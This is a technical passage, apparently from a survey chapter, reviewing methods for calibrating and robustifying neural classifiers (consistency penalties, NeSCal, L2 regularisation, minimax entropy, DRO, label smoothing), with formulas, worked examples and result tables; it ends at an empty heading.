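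Noise can even improve clean accuracy when the ordinary network has enough room for improvement. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) combines a KL penalty under mild noise and blur with a second term, $\max(0, 1 - \gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The second term is zero only if the true class leads by at least 1, so it also discourages the constant solution. On CIFAR-100 with a small ConvNeXt, the consistency penalty alone raised accuracy from 75.5% to 76.2% and lowered ECE from 19.3% to 14.3%. With both terms, accuracy was 77.7% and ECE was 12.6%.

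The gains were larger for a ResNet-50. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 63.4% with ordinary training to 67.8% with the two terms and noise, 68.2% with blur instead of noise, and 69.2% with both perturbations. But the 63.4% baseline was weak. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis got 75.8% from a much smaller ResNet-18 with ordinary training, so the gains may reflect the training recipe more than the noise. *Navigating Noise* also reports no consensus on which kinds of training noise most improve accuracy and calibration.

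Temperature scaling again removes most of the difference in calibration. For the ResNet-50, it reduced ECE from 24.6% to 3.4% for the ordinary network and from 3.1% to 2.7% for the network trained with both terms. But the network trained with both terms still had a lower NLL after scaling, 1.248 against 1.385. Since scaling removes much of the calibration error, this probably reflects better refinement, which is consistent with that network's higher accuracy. Neither Khazem's method nor AugMix slows down the finished classifier, but Khazem's method roughly doubled the time per training step and AugMix roughly tripled it, because each extra view of an image requires its own pass through the network.

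## When agreement between neighbours improves calibration

A consistency penalty can compare two training examples that the network represents similarly, such as two photographs of brown dogs on grass, instead of perturbed copies of one example. Making the network's predictions for the two photographs agree improves calibration if its errors on them differ, but harms calibration if one is harder to classify than the other. Horowitz and Gal express this trade-off as a set of inequalities and base a training method on them.

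### How calibration error spreads between neighbours

ECE describes groups of predictions, but this theory needs an error for a single input. Let $c(x)$ be the network's confidence on input $x$, and let $a(x)$ be the true probability that its predicted class is right. The *pointwise calibration error* is

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = |a(x) - c(x)|.$$

If a blurry image shows a 7 in 70% of cases and the network predicts 7 with confidence 0.85, the pointwise error is 0.15. We cannot measure this error from ordinary data, because each image comes with one label, not a probability. Low pointwise error is also a stricter standard than ordinary calibration. The clinic model has an ECE of zero, but if symptoms show who is sick, its pointwise error is large for every patient.

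For two neighbours $i$ and $j$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathcal{E}_j \le \mathcal{E}_i + |c_i - c_j| + |a_i - a_j|.$$

The error at $j$ is therefore at most the error already present at $i$, plus the difference in confidence, plus the difference in the true probability of being right. A consistency penalty directly controls only the difference in confidence. Confidence is the largest entry of a prediction, so it can differ between neighbours by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Pinsker's inequality limits that sum in terms of a KL divergence. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms, the result is

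$$|c_i - c_j| \le \sqrt{2 \ln 2 \cdot \mathrm{JS}(p_i, p_j)}.$$

With a divergence of 0.01, the confidences differ by at most 0.12. If the error at $i$ is 0.05 and the true probabilities differ by 0.03, the error at $j$ is at most 0.20.

The bound is often loose. Partway through training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the average divergence between neighbours was 0.188, where the bound allows a difference in confidence of 0.51. The bound also weakens along a chain of neighbours. Ten steps with a divergence of 0.01 each allow a total difference of 1.18, although two confidences can differ by at most 1. The inequalities describe a fixed network on its training data, so they do not guarantee calibration on new inputs. They also do not explain how any prediction becomes well calibrated, which depends on the task loss and the labels.

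### When averaging two predictions helps

Rearranging the same inequality shows when agreement is harmful:

$$\mathcal{E}_i + \mathcal{E}_j \ge |a_i - a_j| - |c_i - c_j|$$

If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and the network has the same confidence in both predictions, the two errors add up to at least 0.3. Both predictions can be perfectly calibrated only if their divergence is at least $0.3^2/(2\ln 2)$, or about 0.065, so a penalty that pushes the divergence lower rules this out.

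To find out when agreement helps, Horowitz and Gal replace both predictions with their average. They assume that the two examples have the same predicted class. With signed errors $e_i = c_i - a_i$, averaging changes the sum of the squared errors by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_i - a_j)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_i - e_j)^2.$$

Averaging therefore helps exactly when the errors differ by more than the true probabilities do.

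| Case | True probabilities | Confidences | Average confidence | Errors before | Errors after | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different errors | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.75 | +0.15, −0.05 | +0.05, +0.05 | 0.025 → 0.005 |
| Shared overconfidence | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.10, +0.10 | +0.10, +0.10 | 0.020 → 0.020 |
| Different difficulty | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.75 | 0, 0 | −0.15, +0.15 | 0 → 0.045 |

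Averaging cannot remove overconfidence that both neighbours share. Temperature scaling corrects mainly this shared part, so the two methods should complement each other.

ECE would not reflect the damage when the two examples differ in difficulty. After averaging, both predictions have a confidence of 0.75, and together they are right 75% of the time, so ECE is still zero. With two classes, however, the expected NLL rises from 0.499 to 0.562. All of that increase is refinement error, because the network no longer distinguishes the easier example from the harder one. Strong smoothing can do similar damage to a whole network, which is why Horowitz and Gal tune by NLL.

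A network's errors also vary from one training run to the next. Suppose both neighbours have the same average error, and their errors vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. Averaging then lowers the expected squared error when

$$|a_i - a_j| < \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, averaging helps if the true probabilities differ by less than 0.14 when the errors are independent, but only by less than 0.045 when their correlation is 0.9. Neighbours in one network share its weights and most of their features, so their errors are probably correlated, and averaging probably helps only when the true probabilities are close. A real penalty is also more complicated than averaging, because it moves predictions only part of the way towards each other and affects other inputs too.

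### NeSCal

Horowitz and Gal call their method NeSCal, short for Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration. It works as follows:

1. Train the network with ordinary cross-entropy for a warm-up period.
2. Pass every training example through the network and record its representation, the activations just before the final layer.
3. Link each example to its ten nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between representations. These links stay fixed.
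4. For the rest of training, add the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the set of links $E$ to the loss, with a weight $\lambda_t$ that falls smoothly to zero:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda_t}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j) \in E} \mathrm{JS}(p_i, p_j)$$

The theory motivates the schedule but does not determine it. Early in training, examples with similar representations may have little in common, so linking them would force agreement between easy and hard cases. Later, neighbours' errors may become more alike, leaving less for smoothing to correct. Horowitz and Gal keep cross-entropy as the task loss because the penalty contains no information about the right answer. A loss that is not a proper scoring rule, such as label smoothing or focal loss, could introduce a bias that the penalty would then spread.

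NeSCal adds little to training time because it stores each neighbour's latest prediction instead of computing it again. On CIFAR the increase was less than 1%. The trained network runs at its usual speed.

### Results before and after temperature scaling

Horowitz and Gal compared NeSCal with ordinary training and six other training methods on eleven combinations of data and network. Five used images, three used tabular data and three used text. The table gives accuracy and ECE, in percent, for the image combinations.

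| Data and network | Training | Accuracy | NLL | NLL after scaling | ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 93.70 | 0.207 | 0.186 | 2.46 | 0.64 |
| | NeSCal | 94.28 | 0.184 | 0.170 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 95.11 | 0.197 | 0.158 | 2.75 | 0.70 |
| | NeSCal | 94.94 | 0.175 | 0.157 | 2.39 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 75.29 | 0.878 | 0.849 | 5.90 | 1.61 |
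| | NeSCal | 77.19 | 0.803 | 0.794 | 3.95 | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 76.84 | 0.879 | 0.807 | 8.19 | 1.86 |
| | NeSCal | 78.10 | 0.776 | 0.761 | 4.60 | 1.54 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 64.29 | 1.470 | 1.442 | 5.75 | 1.98 |
| | NeSCal | 64.51 | 1.413 | 1.410 | 2.02 | 1.74 |

NeSCal had a lower NLL than ordinary training in all eleven settings, both before and after temperature scaling. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it lowered NLL by 0.076 before scaling and 0.055 after. The two networks had almost the same ECE after scaling, so most of the gain was probably in refinement, which temperature scaling cannot provide. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, however, scaling reduced the gain from 0.022 to 0.001, well within the variation between runs. NeSCal had the lowest NLL after scaling of the eight training methods in seven of the eight image and table settings.

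NeSCal also improved the ranking of predictions by confidence. AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was higher than with ordinary training in all five image settings. With ResNet-50, the average error rate over all levels of coverage fell by about 15.5% on CIFAR-10 and 13.5% on CIFAR-100, although part of the drop came from higher accuracy.

Accuracy rose in nine of the eleven settings. It fell by 0.17 points for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and by 0.12 points on Amazon reviews with five ratings, both within the variation between runs. NeSCal therefore doesn't clearly reduce accuracy, but the size of the gains is less certain. Horowitz and Gal kept each network from the epoch with the lowest validation NLL. An ordinary network's NLL can rise while its accuracy is still improving, so this rule may understate the baseline's accuracy. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency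 Calibration*, used a similar Wide ResNet trained with ordinary cross-entropy for 350 epochs instead of 200. It reached 79.3% on CIFAR-100, more than either Wide ResNet in the table. Horowitz and Gal also tuned NeSCal more on the image datasets, trying up to 35 combinations of starting epoch and strength, compared with two strengths for label smoothing.

NeSCal's ECE is less competitive without temperature scaling. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it was 4.60%, compared with 1.87% for focal loss. This fits the theory, because focal loss lowers confidence broadly, while agreement between neighbours does not correct overconfidence they share. But NeSCal nearly halved the ordinary network's ECE in the same test, so the penalty must also have an effect during training that the averaging argument does not describe, possibly limiting overfitting.

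### Where agreement helps little

Any smoothing might reduce overfitting, whether or not the linked examples are similar. To test this, Horowitz and Gal linked each example to random others instead of its nearest neighbours, and NLL was higher in all three comparisons. Closer agreement between neighbours does not always help, however. Keeping $\lambda$ constant instead of letting it decay brought neighbours into closer agreement by the end of training in the two ResNet-50 networks they examined, but it worsened accuracy and NLL in all four CIFAR settings.

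The penalty had little effect on some datasets because neighbours already had similar predictions. On two of the tabular datasets and both sets of Amazon reviews, the average divergence between neighbours was between 0.003 and 0.013 when the penalty began, and NLL improved by less than 1%. Neighbours disagreed the most on Tiny-ImageNet, where the average divergence was 0.254 and only 54% of linked pairs had the same predicted class, so many links probably joined examples that should have different predictions. NLL improved by 3.9% there, compared with 8.6% to 11.7% in the four CIFAR settings.

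These measurements do not reliably predict how much NeSCal will help. On 20 Newsgroups and on Helena, a tabular dataset with 100 classes, they were similar to those on CIFAR, but NLL improved by only 1.3% and 0.5%. Horowitz and Gal suggest that the networks there were too shallow, or had too many fixed features, to change their representations much. If neighbours are wrong because of a feature they share, making them agree does not correct the error. On 20 Newsgroups, label smoothing reached an accuracy of 83.2% and an NLL of 0.64, compared with 77.2% and 0.80 for NeSCal.

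Under image corruption, NeSCal improved accuracy in all five image settings, and NLL and ECE in four. When Horowitz and Gal made some training labels wrong at random, ECE improved in all four tests but NLL improved in only one, so reporting ECE alone would have made these tests look like a clear success.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Tao and colleagues use agreement without changing the training at all. Their method, Consistency Calibration, perturbs an input $T$ times and takes the share of copies assigned to each class as its probability:

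$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_t) = k\bigr]$$

If 83 of 100 altered copies of a photograph come out as "cat", the network's confidence in "cat" becomes 0.83.

They first tried this on CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-50. Random crops and flips, the same changes used in training, reduced ECE substantially. Mild colour changes reduced it further, below the level temperature scaling reached. Once the colour changes exceeded a strength of 0.1, accuracy fell and ECE rose sharply. Adding blur made both worse.

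The method depends on the strength of the perturbations. If they are tiny, the network assigns every copy the same class and every confidence is 1. If they are too strong, the copies no longer resemble the input. Adding strong noise inside one of the ResNet's first three blocks of layers reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes, while ECE rose to roughly 50%. An ECE that large at such low accuracy means that the copies often agreed on a wrong class. This is another form of shared error that cannot be detected from agreement between copies.

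The main version of the method adds noise to the logits, which is much faster because the network runs only once. Among predictions with over 99% confidence, wrong ones tend to have a smaller gap between their two largest logits than right ones. The method relies on this difference, which is hard to see after softmax. If the gap is 6 for one prediction and 12 for another, and the other classes are negligible, softmax gives both a confidence above 0.997. But when random noise between −8 and 8 is added to each logit, the leading class stays ahead 80% of the time with a gap of 6 and 97% with a gap of 12.

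Adding noise to the logits remaps the network's outputs, because the result depends only on the original logits, apart from random variation between draws. It does not test how the network responds to similar inputs. If the noise came from a Gumbel distribution of scale $T$, the shares would on average equal the temperature-scaled probabilities at temperature $T$. Tao and colleagues use uniform or Gaussian noise, which gives the remapping a different shape.

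For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Consistency Calibration reduced ECE from 17.52% to 1.25%, compared with 5.71% for temperature scaling, and accuracy stayed at 76.7%. But Tao and colleagues chose the noise by its ECE on validation data, which favours their method when ECE is the measure. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the method raised NLL from 0.961 to 1.406, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.948. A likely reason is that a class predicted in none of the 1,000 draws gets a probability of zero, and the NLL penalty for this has no upper limit if that class is correct. The method can therefore give a good confidence for the top class but poor probabilities for the others.

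### L2 regularisation and smooth calibration error

An ordinary L2 penalty, which penalises the squared size of a model, can also make neighbours agree. The clearest case is a *kernel method*, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities $k(x, x_i)$ between an input and the training examples. Such a function has a norm $\lVert f \rVert$, and

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \lVert f \rVert \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

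The square root is small for similar inputs, so a function with a small norm must give them similar predictions. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) studies how penalising this norm affects calibration in binary classification.

Let $f(X)$ be the predicted probability of the positive class, and let $Y$ be 1 for positive cases and 0 for the rest. The *smooth calibration error* is

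$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{h}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\bigr],$$

where $h$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that never change faster than their input. The best $h$ is positive where the predictions are too low and negative where they are too high. Its limited slope replaces the bins of ECE, so a tiny change in the predictions cannot cause a jump in the error. Consider again the model that predicts 1/4 or 3/4 for a fair coin. One wide bin gives it an error of zero, but its smooth calibration error is 0.0625.

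Błasiok and co-authors showed in 2023 that the smooth calibration error is small exactly when no gentle remapping of the predictions would lower the squared loss by much. Fujisawa and Futami apply this to a model that minimises the average squared loss plus $\lambda\lVert f \rVert^2$. If the remapped model has a norm of at most 1, its penalty is at most $\lambda$. The remapping then can't lower the squared loss by more than $\lambda$, because the total would fall below the minimum. The smooth calibration error on the training data is therefore at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. If training stops short of the minimum, the remaining gap in the objective is added to $\lambda$ under the root.

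The argument assumes that the remapped model belongs to the same class and stays within the same norm limit. This is a strong assumption, because remapping can make a function up to twice as steep and so raise its norm. Fujisawa and Futami show that the class contains the remapped functions for one common kernel, the Laplace kernel, when the input is a single number. It does not contain them for the Laplace kernel with several inputs or for the Gaussian kernel. For those cases, they prove a bound that shrinks more slowly as the amount of data grows. Single-number inputs occur in practice, for instance when a second model corrects the output of a trained network.

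A smaller $\lambda$ gives a better guarantee on the training data, so the L2 penalty is not what calibrates the model there. Its benefit is on new data, where it limits overfitting. For the Laplace kernel with a single input and $n$ training examples, the bound on new data is roughly

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) \le \sqrt{\lambda} + \frac{30}{\sqrt{n\lambda}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and the best choice of $\lambda$, the right side of the bound is 1.10, although the error cannot exceed 1. With a million examples it is 0.35. The bound is therefore more useful for describing the trade-off than for estimating the error. In experiments on synthetic data, kernel ridge regression had its lowest smooth calibration error at a moderate $\lambda$. With kernel logistic regression, a very large $\lambda$ brought the error close to zero because the model predicted the overall class frequency for every input, as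 the clinic model does.

None of this is a guarantee for deep networks. Weight decay penalises the individual weights rather than the norm of the function, and training may stop far from the minimum. Overfitting is a bigger obstacle. A network that has memorised its training set is right on every training example with confidence near 1, so its smooth calibration error there is close to zero. Its overconfidence appears only on new data, where the general bound adds six times a measure of how well the model class can fit random noise. For a network that can fit random labels, this term is about 3, so the bound is uninformative. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay improved the calibration of deep networks, but this theorem does not explain why.

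## Worst-case risk and the case for cautious predictions

Another argument for cautious predictions applies when the forecaster only partly knows the true probabilities. It relies on *worst-case risk*, the highest expected loss over a stated set of possible true probabilities. A theorem links low worst-case risk to high entropy, but which prediction it favors depends on the set. The usual entropy penalties don't specify a set, so the theorem may support them less than it seems to.

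### The forecasting game

*Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) describes a game between a forecaster and an opponent called Nature. Both know a set $\Gamma$ of distributions over the classes. The forecaster chooses a prediction $q$, Nature chooses a distribution $P$ from $\Gamma$, and the forecaster's loss is the expected log loss of $q$ under $P$.

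If Nature had to choose first, the forecaster would reply with $q = P$ and pay the entropy $H(P)$. Nature would therefore choose the distribution in $\Gamma$ with the highest entropy. If the forecaster chooses first, Nature can pick whichever $P$ makes that prediction most expensive. Choosing second is never a disadvantage, so

$$\max_{P \in \Gamma} \min_q \mathbb{E}_P[-\log q(Y)] \;\le\; \min_q \max_{P \in \Gamma} \mathbb{E}_P[-\log q(Y)].$$

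The left side is the maximum entropy, and the right side is the lowest worst-case risk any prediction can achieve. By the theorem, the two sides are equal under very general conditions when $\Gamma$ is closed (it contains its limits) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). The maximum-entropy distribution is then the *minimax* prediction, the one with the lowest worst-case risk.

If $\Gamma$ is not convex, the minimax prediction can lie outside it. Suppose $\Gamma$ contains only (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Both have an entropy of 0.33 nats (using natural logarithms), but predicting either one gives an expected log loss of 2.08 if the other is the true distribution. The minimax prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which gives an expected log loss of 0.69 in both cases.

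With finitely many classes and a bounded loss, the two sides are equal if the set is closed and convex. Log loss is unbounded, so the general proofs need a further condition, such as smoothness of the entropy. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, extend the game to matrices whose eigenvalues act as probabilities. They keep every eigenvalue above a small positive number so that the loss stays finite.

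### Three classes and one known probability

Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and the forecaster knows only that $P(A) = 0.7$. The distribution with the highest entropy splits the rest evenly, giving (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). Its expected loss is

$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.15 \approx 0.82 \text{ nats}$$

however Nature divides the remaining 0.3 between B and C. No prediction can guarantee a lower loss, because Nature could choose (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) itself, and every prediction costs at least 0.82 against that distribution.

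The table compares this prediction with four others. The last column gives the loss if the true distribution happens to be (0.7, 0.25, 0.05).

| Prediction | Lowest loss | Highest loss | Loss if B is more likely than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.666 | 1.148 | 0.746 |
| The same, smoothed with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 1.051 | 0.753 |
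| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Uniform | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

A forecaster who favours B without evidence risks a loss of 1.15. Lowering A to 0.6 gives a prediction with higher entropy than the minimax prediction, but the forecaster is still worse off, so caution helps only where the forecaster lacks knowledge.

The minimax prediction loses no accuracy here, because A is the best guess however B and C split the remaining probability. But if the forecaster knew only that $P(A) = 0.4$, the minimax prediction would be (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which favours A even though B could have a probability of 0.6. Guarding against the worst case can therefore reduce accuracy in the cases that actually occur.

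Topsøe proved the result for log loss in 1979. Grünwald and Dawid extended it to other losses, each with its own version of entropy. They take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy, and they warn that minimax methods have problems of their own.

### Predicting a label from an input

In *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, Farnia and Tse (2016) consider the worst case over joint distributions of inputs and labels that meet two restrictions. The inputs must have the same distribution as in the data. For each class, the average of the input features multiplied by a 0-or-1 indicator of that class must also match the data, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$. Under conditions like those above, the minimax classifier comes from the distribution in this set with the highest average entropy of the label given the input.

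For log loss, they show that finding this distribution is the same as a familiar training problem:

$$\max_{P \in \Gamma} H(Y \mid X) = \min_A \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_A(Y \mid X)\bigr] + \sum_i \varepsilon_i \lVert A_i \rVert_*$$

Here $p_A$ is a softmax whose logits are linear in the features, $A_i$ holds the weights for class $i$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ measures their size. With no tolerance, the right side is ordinary logistic regression trained with NLL, so the minimax classifier needs no entropy bonus. With some tolerance, the extra term penalises large weights.

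The simplest case has two classes and no features. If 90% of the labels are positive and the tolerance is zero, the set contains only one distribution and the minimax prediction is 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.02, the positive rate could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92, and the minimax prediction is 0.88. The confidence penalty gives almost the same prediction, 0.879, at $\beta = 0.1$. But the two methods agree over only part of the range of positive rates. If all the labels are positive, the minimax prediction is 0.98 with the same tolerance, while the confidence penalty gives 0.99995.

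This guarantee covers only distributions with the same inputs and nearly the same averages. It is also less useful for a large neural network. If the features are rich enough to distinguish every training example and the tolerance is zero, the set contains only the distribution with the training labels, so the minimax prediction is certain about every training example. A network also learns its features from the labels, so the set is not fixed before training.

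### From the theorem to a penalty

The theorem maximises entropy among the distributions that the data allow, but an entropy penalty pulls every prediction toward the uniform distribution with the same weight, even where the data determine the answer.

In the three-class example, label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ turns the minimax prediction into (0.663, 0.168, 0.168), which raises the worst-case loss slightly, from 0.819 to 0.822. But for the unsupported prediction (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), smoothing lowers the worst-case loss from 1.148 to 1.051, and if that prediction was correct, it raises the loss by only 0.007 nats. A penalty can therefore reduce worst-case risk with little increase in loss when a network is more confident than its data justify. The smoothed prediction is still far from the minimax one, because the penalty treats the known probability of A and the guess about B and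 C alike.

Without any constraints, $\Gamma$ contains every distribution, and the theorem's optimal prediction is uniform for every input. With ten classes, this guarantees a loss of 2.30 nats and an accuracy no better than guessing. A very large $\beta$ in the confidence penalty also makes predictions nearly uniform. The theorem cannot justify a particular $\beta$ unless someone specifies which distributions are possible.

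### Distributionally robust optimisation

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) states the set openly. It trains a model $h$ for the worst distribution $Q$ in a set $\mathcal{U}$ around a reference distribution:

$$\min_h \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(P_{\text{ref}})} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\bigl[\ell(h(x), y)\bigr]$$

The set usually contains every distribution within some distance of the data. If that distance is a KL divergence, the distributions can differ from the data only in how much weight each example gets. A *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one would have to move the data, also allows the inputs themselves to change.

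A common form of the KL version replaces the average loss with $\tau \log\bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\bigr)$. For two examples with losses of 0.1 and 2 and $\tau = 1$, this gives 1.45 instead of the average of 1.05, and the harder example gets 87% of the weight in the gradient. Extra weight on hard examples is useful if they come from a rare group but harmful if their labels are wrong. Dynamic regularisation, described earlier, takes the opposite approach and ignores the labels of the examples with the highest losses.

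In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) sort training methods by their reference distribution, the set of distributions around it, and whether they train the model for the worst or the best case in that set.

| Method | Reference distribution | Set around it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Data with softened labels | None | None |
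| Mixup (blends pairs of examples and their labels) | Blended data | None | None |
| Label relaxation | Original data | Nearby label distributions | Best |
| DRO | Original data | Nearby distributions | Worst |

Label smoothing changes the reference distribution and then minimises the average loss under it, so it does not guard against a worst case, though it may still help in practice. The confidence penalty does not obviously fit this framework, because its extra term depends on the model's prediction rather than on a distribution of labels.

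The two methods differ in linear regression with labels of −1 and 1. Hanselle and colleagues show that label smoothing with strength $\alpha$ multiplies every weight by $1 - \alpha$. This shrinks all the predictions but keeps their signs, so the predicted classes don't change. DRO with a small Wasserstein distance adds a penalty on the size of the weights, as the tolerance did for Farnia and Tse. In both results, the worst case leads to a weight penalty, not an entropy penalty.

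The researchers also compared the methods in practice by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and testing it on corrupted images. In a second experiment, they trained a model on people's judgements of which chatbot answer was more helpful, then tested it on judgements of which was less harmful. The table gives percentages for settings chosen on data like the training data.

| Training | Corrupted images: error | ECE | Preferences: error | ECE |
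|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1 | 15.9 | 49.0 | 8.1 |
| Label smoothing | 25.8 | 14.0 | 48.0 | 6.7 |
| Mixup | 23.0 | 10.7 | 46.1 | 2.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.0 | 15.9 | 38.8 | 4.7 |
| DRO, reweighting | 26.0 | 14.2 | 49.2 | 7.1 |
| DRO, Wasserstein | 19.5 | 11.6 | 40.1 | 4.4 |

The Wasserstein version did far better than label smoothing on both tasks, while reweighting barely helped. The choice of set therefore mattered more than the decision to train for a worst case. The main results cover only shifted data, so they do not show how much accuracy the methods lose on clean data, and they leave out temperature scaling. The researchers chose settings separately for error and ECE, so the two figures in each row may come from different models.

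Combinations of methods could do better still. With settings chosen on other kinds of corruption, the best combination had an error of 14.8%, against 16.7% for the best single method. For ECE, the figures were 2.4% and 10.1%.

### Smoothing labels for the worst case

A pessimistic form of label smoothing does exist. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, let Nature choose any softened label that keeps at least $1 - \alpha$ on the given class. With log loss, the worst choice puts all the spare probability on the class that the network considers least likely. The resulting loss is

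$$-\log p_y + \alpha\,\bigl(z_y - \min_k z_k\bigr),$$

so the method penalises the gap between the true class's logit and the lowest one. They call it *adversarial label smoothing*. Suppose the prediction is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), the label is A and $\alpha = 0.1$. The loss is 0.357 with the original label, 0.540 if the spare 0.1 is shared between B and C, and 0.621 if it all goes to C.

The 2019 account treats ordinary smoothing as one choice of label from the same set, whereas the 2026 framework treats it as a change to the data. The two are compatible because ordinary smoothing uses a fixed label from the set, without searching for the worst one. The 2026 framework also has a pessimistic option for labels, called adversarial label shift.

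Grünwald and Dawid's theorem shows that the ideal prediction for the pessimistic version is the maximum-entropy distribution in the set. If the given label is certain to be right, this distribution puts $1 - \alpha$ on that class and divides the rest equally among the others. Ordinary label smoothing has the same optimum when it shares the spare probability among the wrong classes only, and this is the strongest support the theorem gives it.

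The match fails when the labels are uncertain. With two classes, a true probability of 0.7 and $\alpha = 0.1$, Nature can make the probability anything from 0.63 to 0.73, so the minimax prediction is 0.63. Ordinary smoothing gives 0.66. With a true probability of 0.55, Nature's range is 0.495 to 0.595, which includes 0.5, so the minimax prediction is 0.5. Every input with a true probability between about 0.44 and 0.56 gets this prediction, which doesn't show which class is more likely. Ordinary label smoothing is also biased at its optimum, but it keeps the classes in order. The pessimistic version can lose both refinement and accuracy on ambiguous inputs, even with unlimited data.

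Goibert and Dohmatob nevertheless report that their smoothing methods improved accuracy on both ordinary images and images altered to fool the network. Their game concerns only changes to labels, so it does not guarantee the gains on altered images.

### Worst-case transformations

Consistency penalties have a worst-case theory too. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) consider a set of transformations $\mathcal{A}$, such as rotations of up to 60 degrees. Their worst-case error counts an input as wrong if any transformation in the set leads to a wrong prediction. They train on the transformation with the highest loss and add a penalty, called *alignment regularisation*, on the difference between the network's outputs for the original and transformed images.

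Their theorem bounds the worst-case error on new data by

$$\text{training error} + \sum_i \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_i') \rVert_1 + \phi,$$

where $f$ gives the predicted probabilities, $x_i'$ is the worst transformed version of $x_i$, and $\phi$ allows for finite data. The theorem assumes that transformations never change the correct label and that an image's transformed versions stay closer to it, in the network's outputs, than to other images. It also assumes that the worst case on the training data is the worst case in general.

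The bound has two serious problems. First, it sums the disagreement over all training examples instead of averaging it. With 50,000 images and an average disagreement of only 0.01, the sum is 500, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Second, the proof requires the output for the true class to be at least 1 under every transformation. A probability meets this condition only if it is exactly 1, in which case no transformation could cause an error.

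A simpler argument supports the basic idea, at least for the training data. If the true class leads every other class by a margin $m$, a transformation can change the predicted class only if the probabilities change by at least $m$ in total. Suppose a network classifies 95% of its training images correctly with a margin of at least 0.5, and the average disagreement under the worst transformation is 0.02. At most $0.02/0.5 = 4\%$ of images can have a disagreement of 0.5 or more. Adding the other 5% of images gives a worst-case training error of at most 9%. The argument requires correct predictions as well as agreement, so it doesn't help a network that makes the same prediction for every input.

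Worst-case error can never be lower than ordinary error, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the options. An upper bound on worst-case error therefore limits ordinary error too, but it does not show that the penalty improves clean accuracy. The table gives results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained it on the original images and one extreme version of each, then tested it on the worst of five or six versions. The texture changes remove fine detail, and the contrast changes include negatives.

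| Change | Training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Ordinary | 88.5 | 38.3 |
| | Transformed images | 86.3 | 76.5 |
| | Transformed images and penalty | 82.0 | 79.4 |
| Rotation | Ordinary | 88.5 | 15.3 |
| | Transformed images | 81.1 | 49.0 |
| | Transformed images and penalty | 78.1 | 51.1 |
| Contrast | Ordinary | 88.5 | 54.5 |
| | Transformed images | 85.2 | 77.7 |
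| | Transformed images and penalty | 86.9 | 83.4 |

As with AugMix, most of the gain came from the transformed images. For texture, the penalty raised worst-case accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. This fits the earlier explanation of why Gaussian noise lowers clean accuracy. The researchers chose the penalty's strength based on worst-case accuracy, so a weaker penalty might have lowered clean accuracy less.

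Worst-case training with the penalty can also raise clean accuracy. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, it raised a ResNet-18 from 75.6% to 77.2% and a ResNet-101 from 77.8% to 78.7%. None of these experiments measured calibration, and the theorem covers only classification errors.

### Caution on unfamiliar inputs

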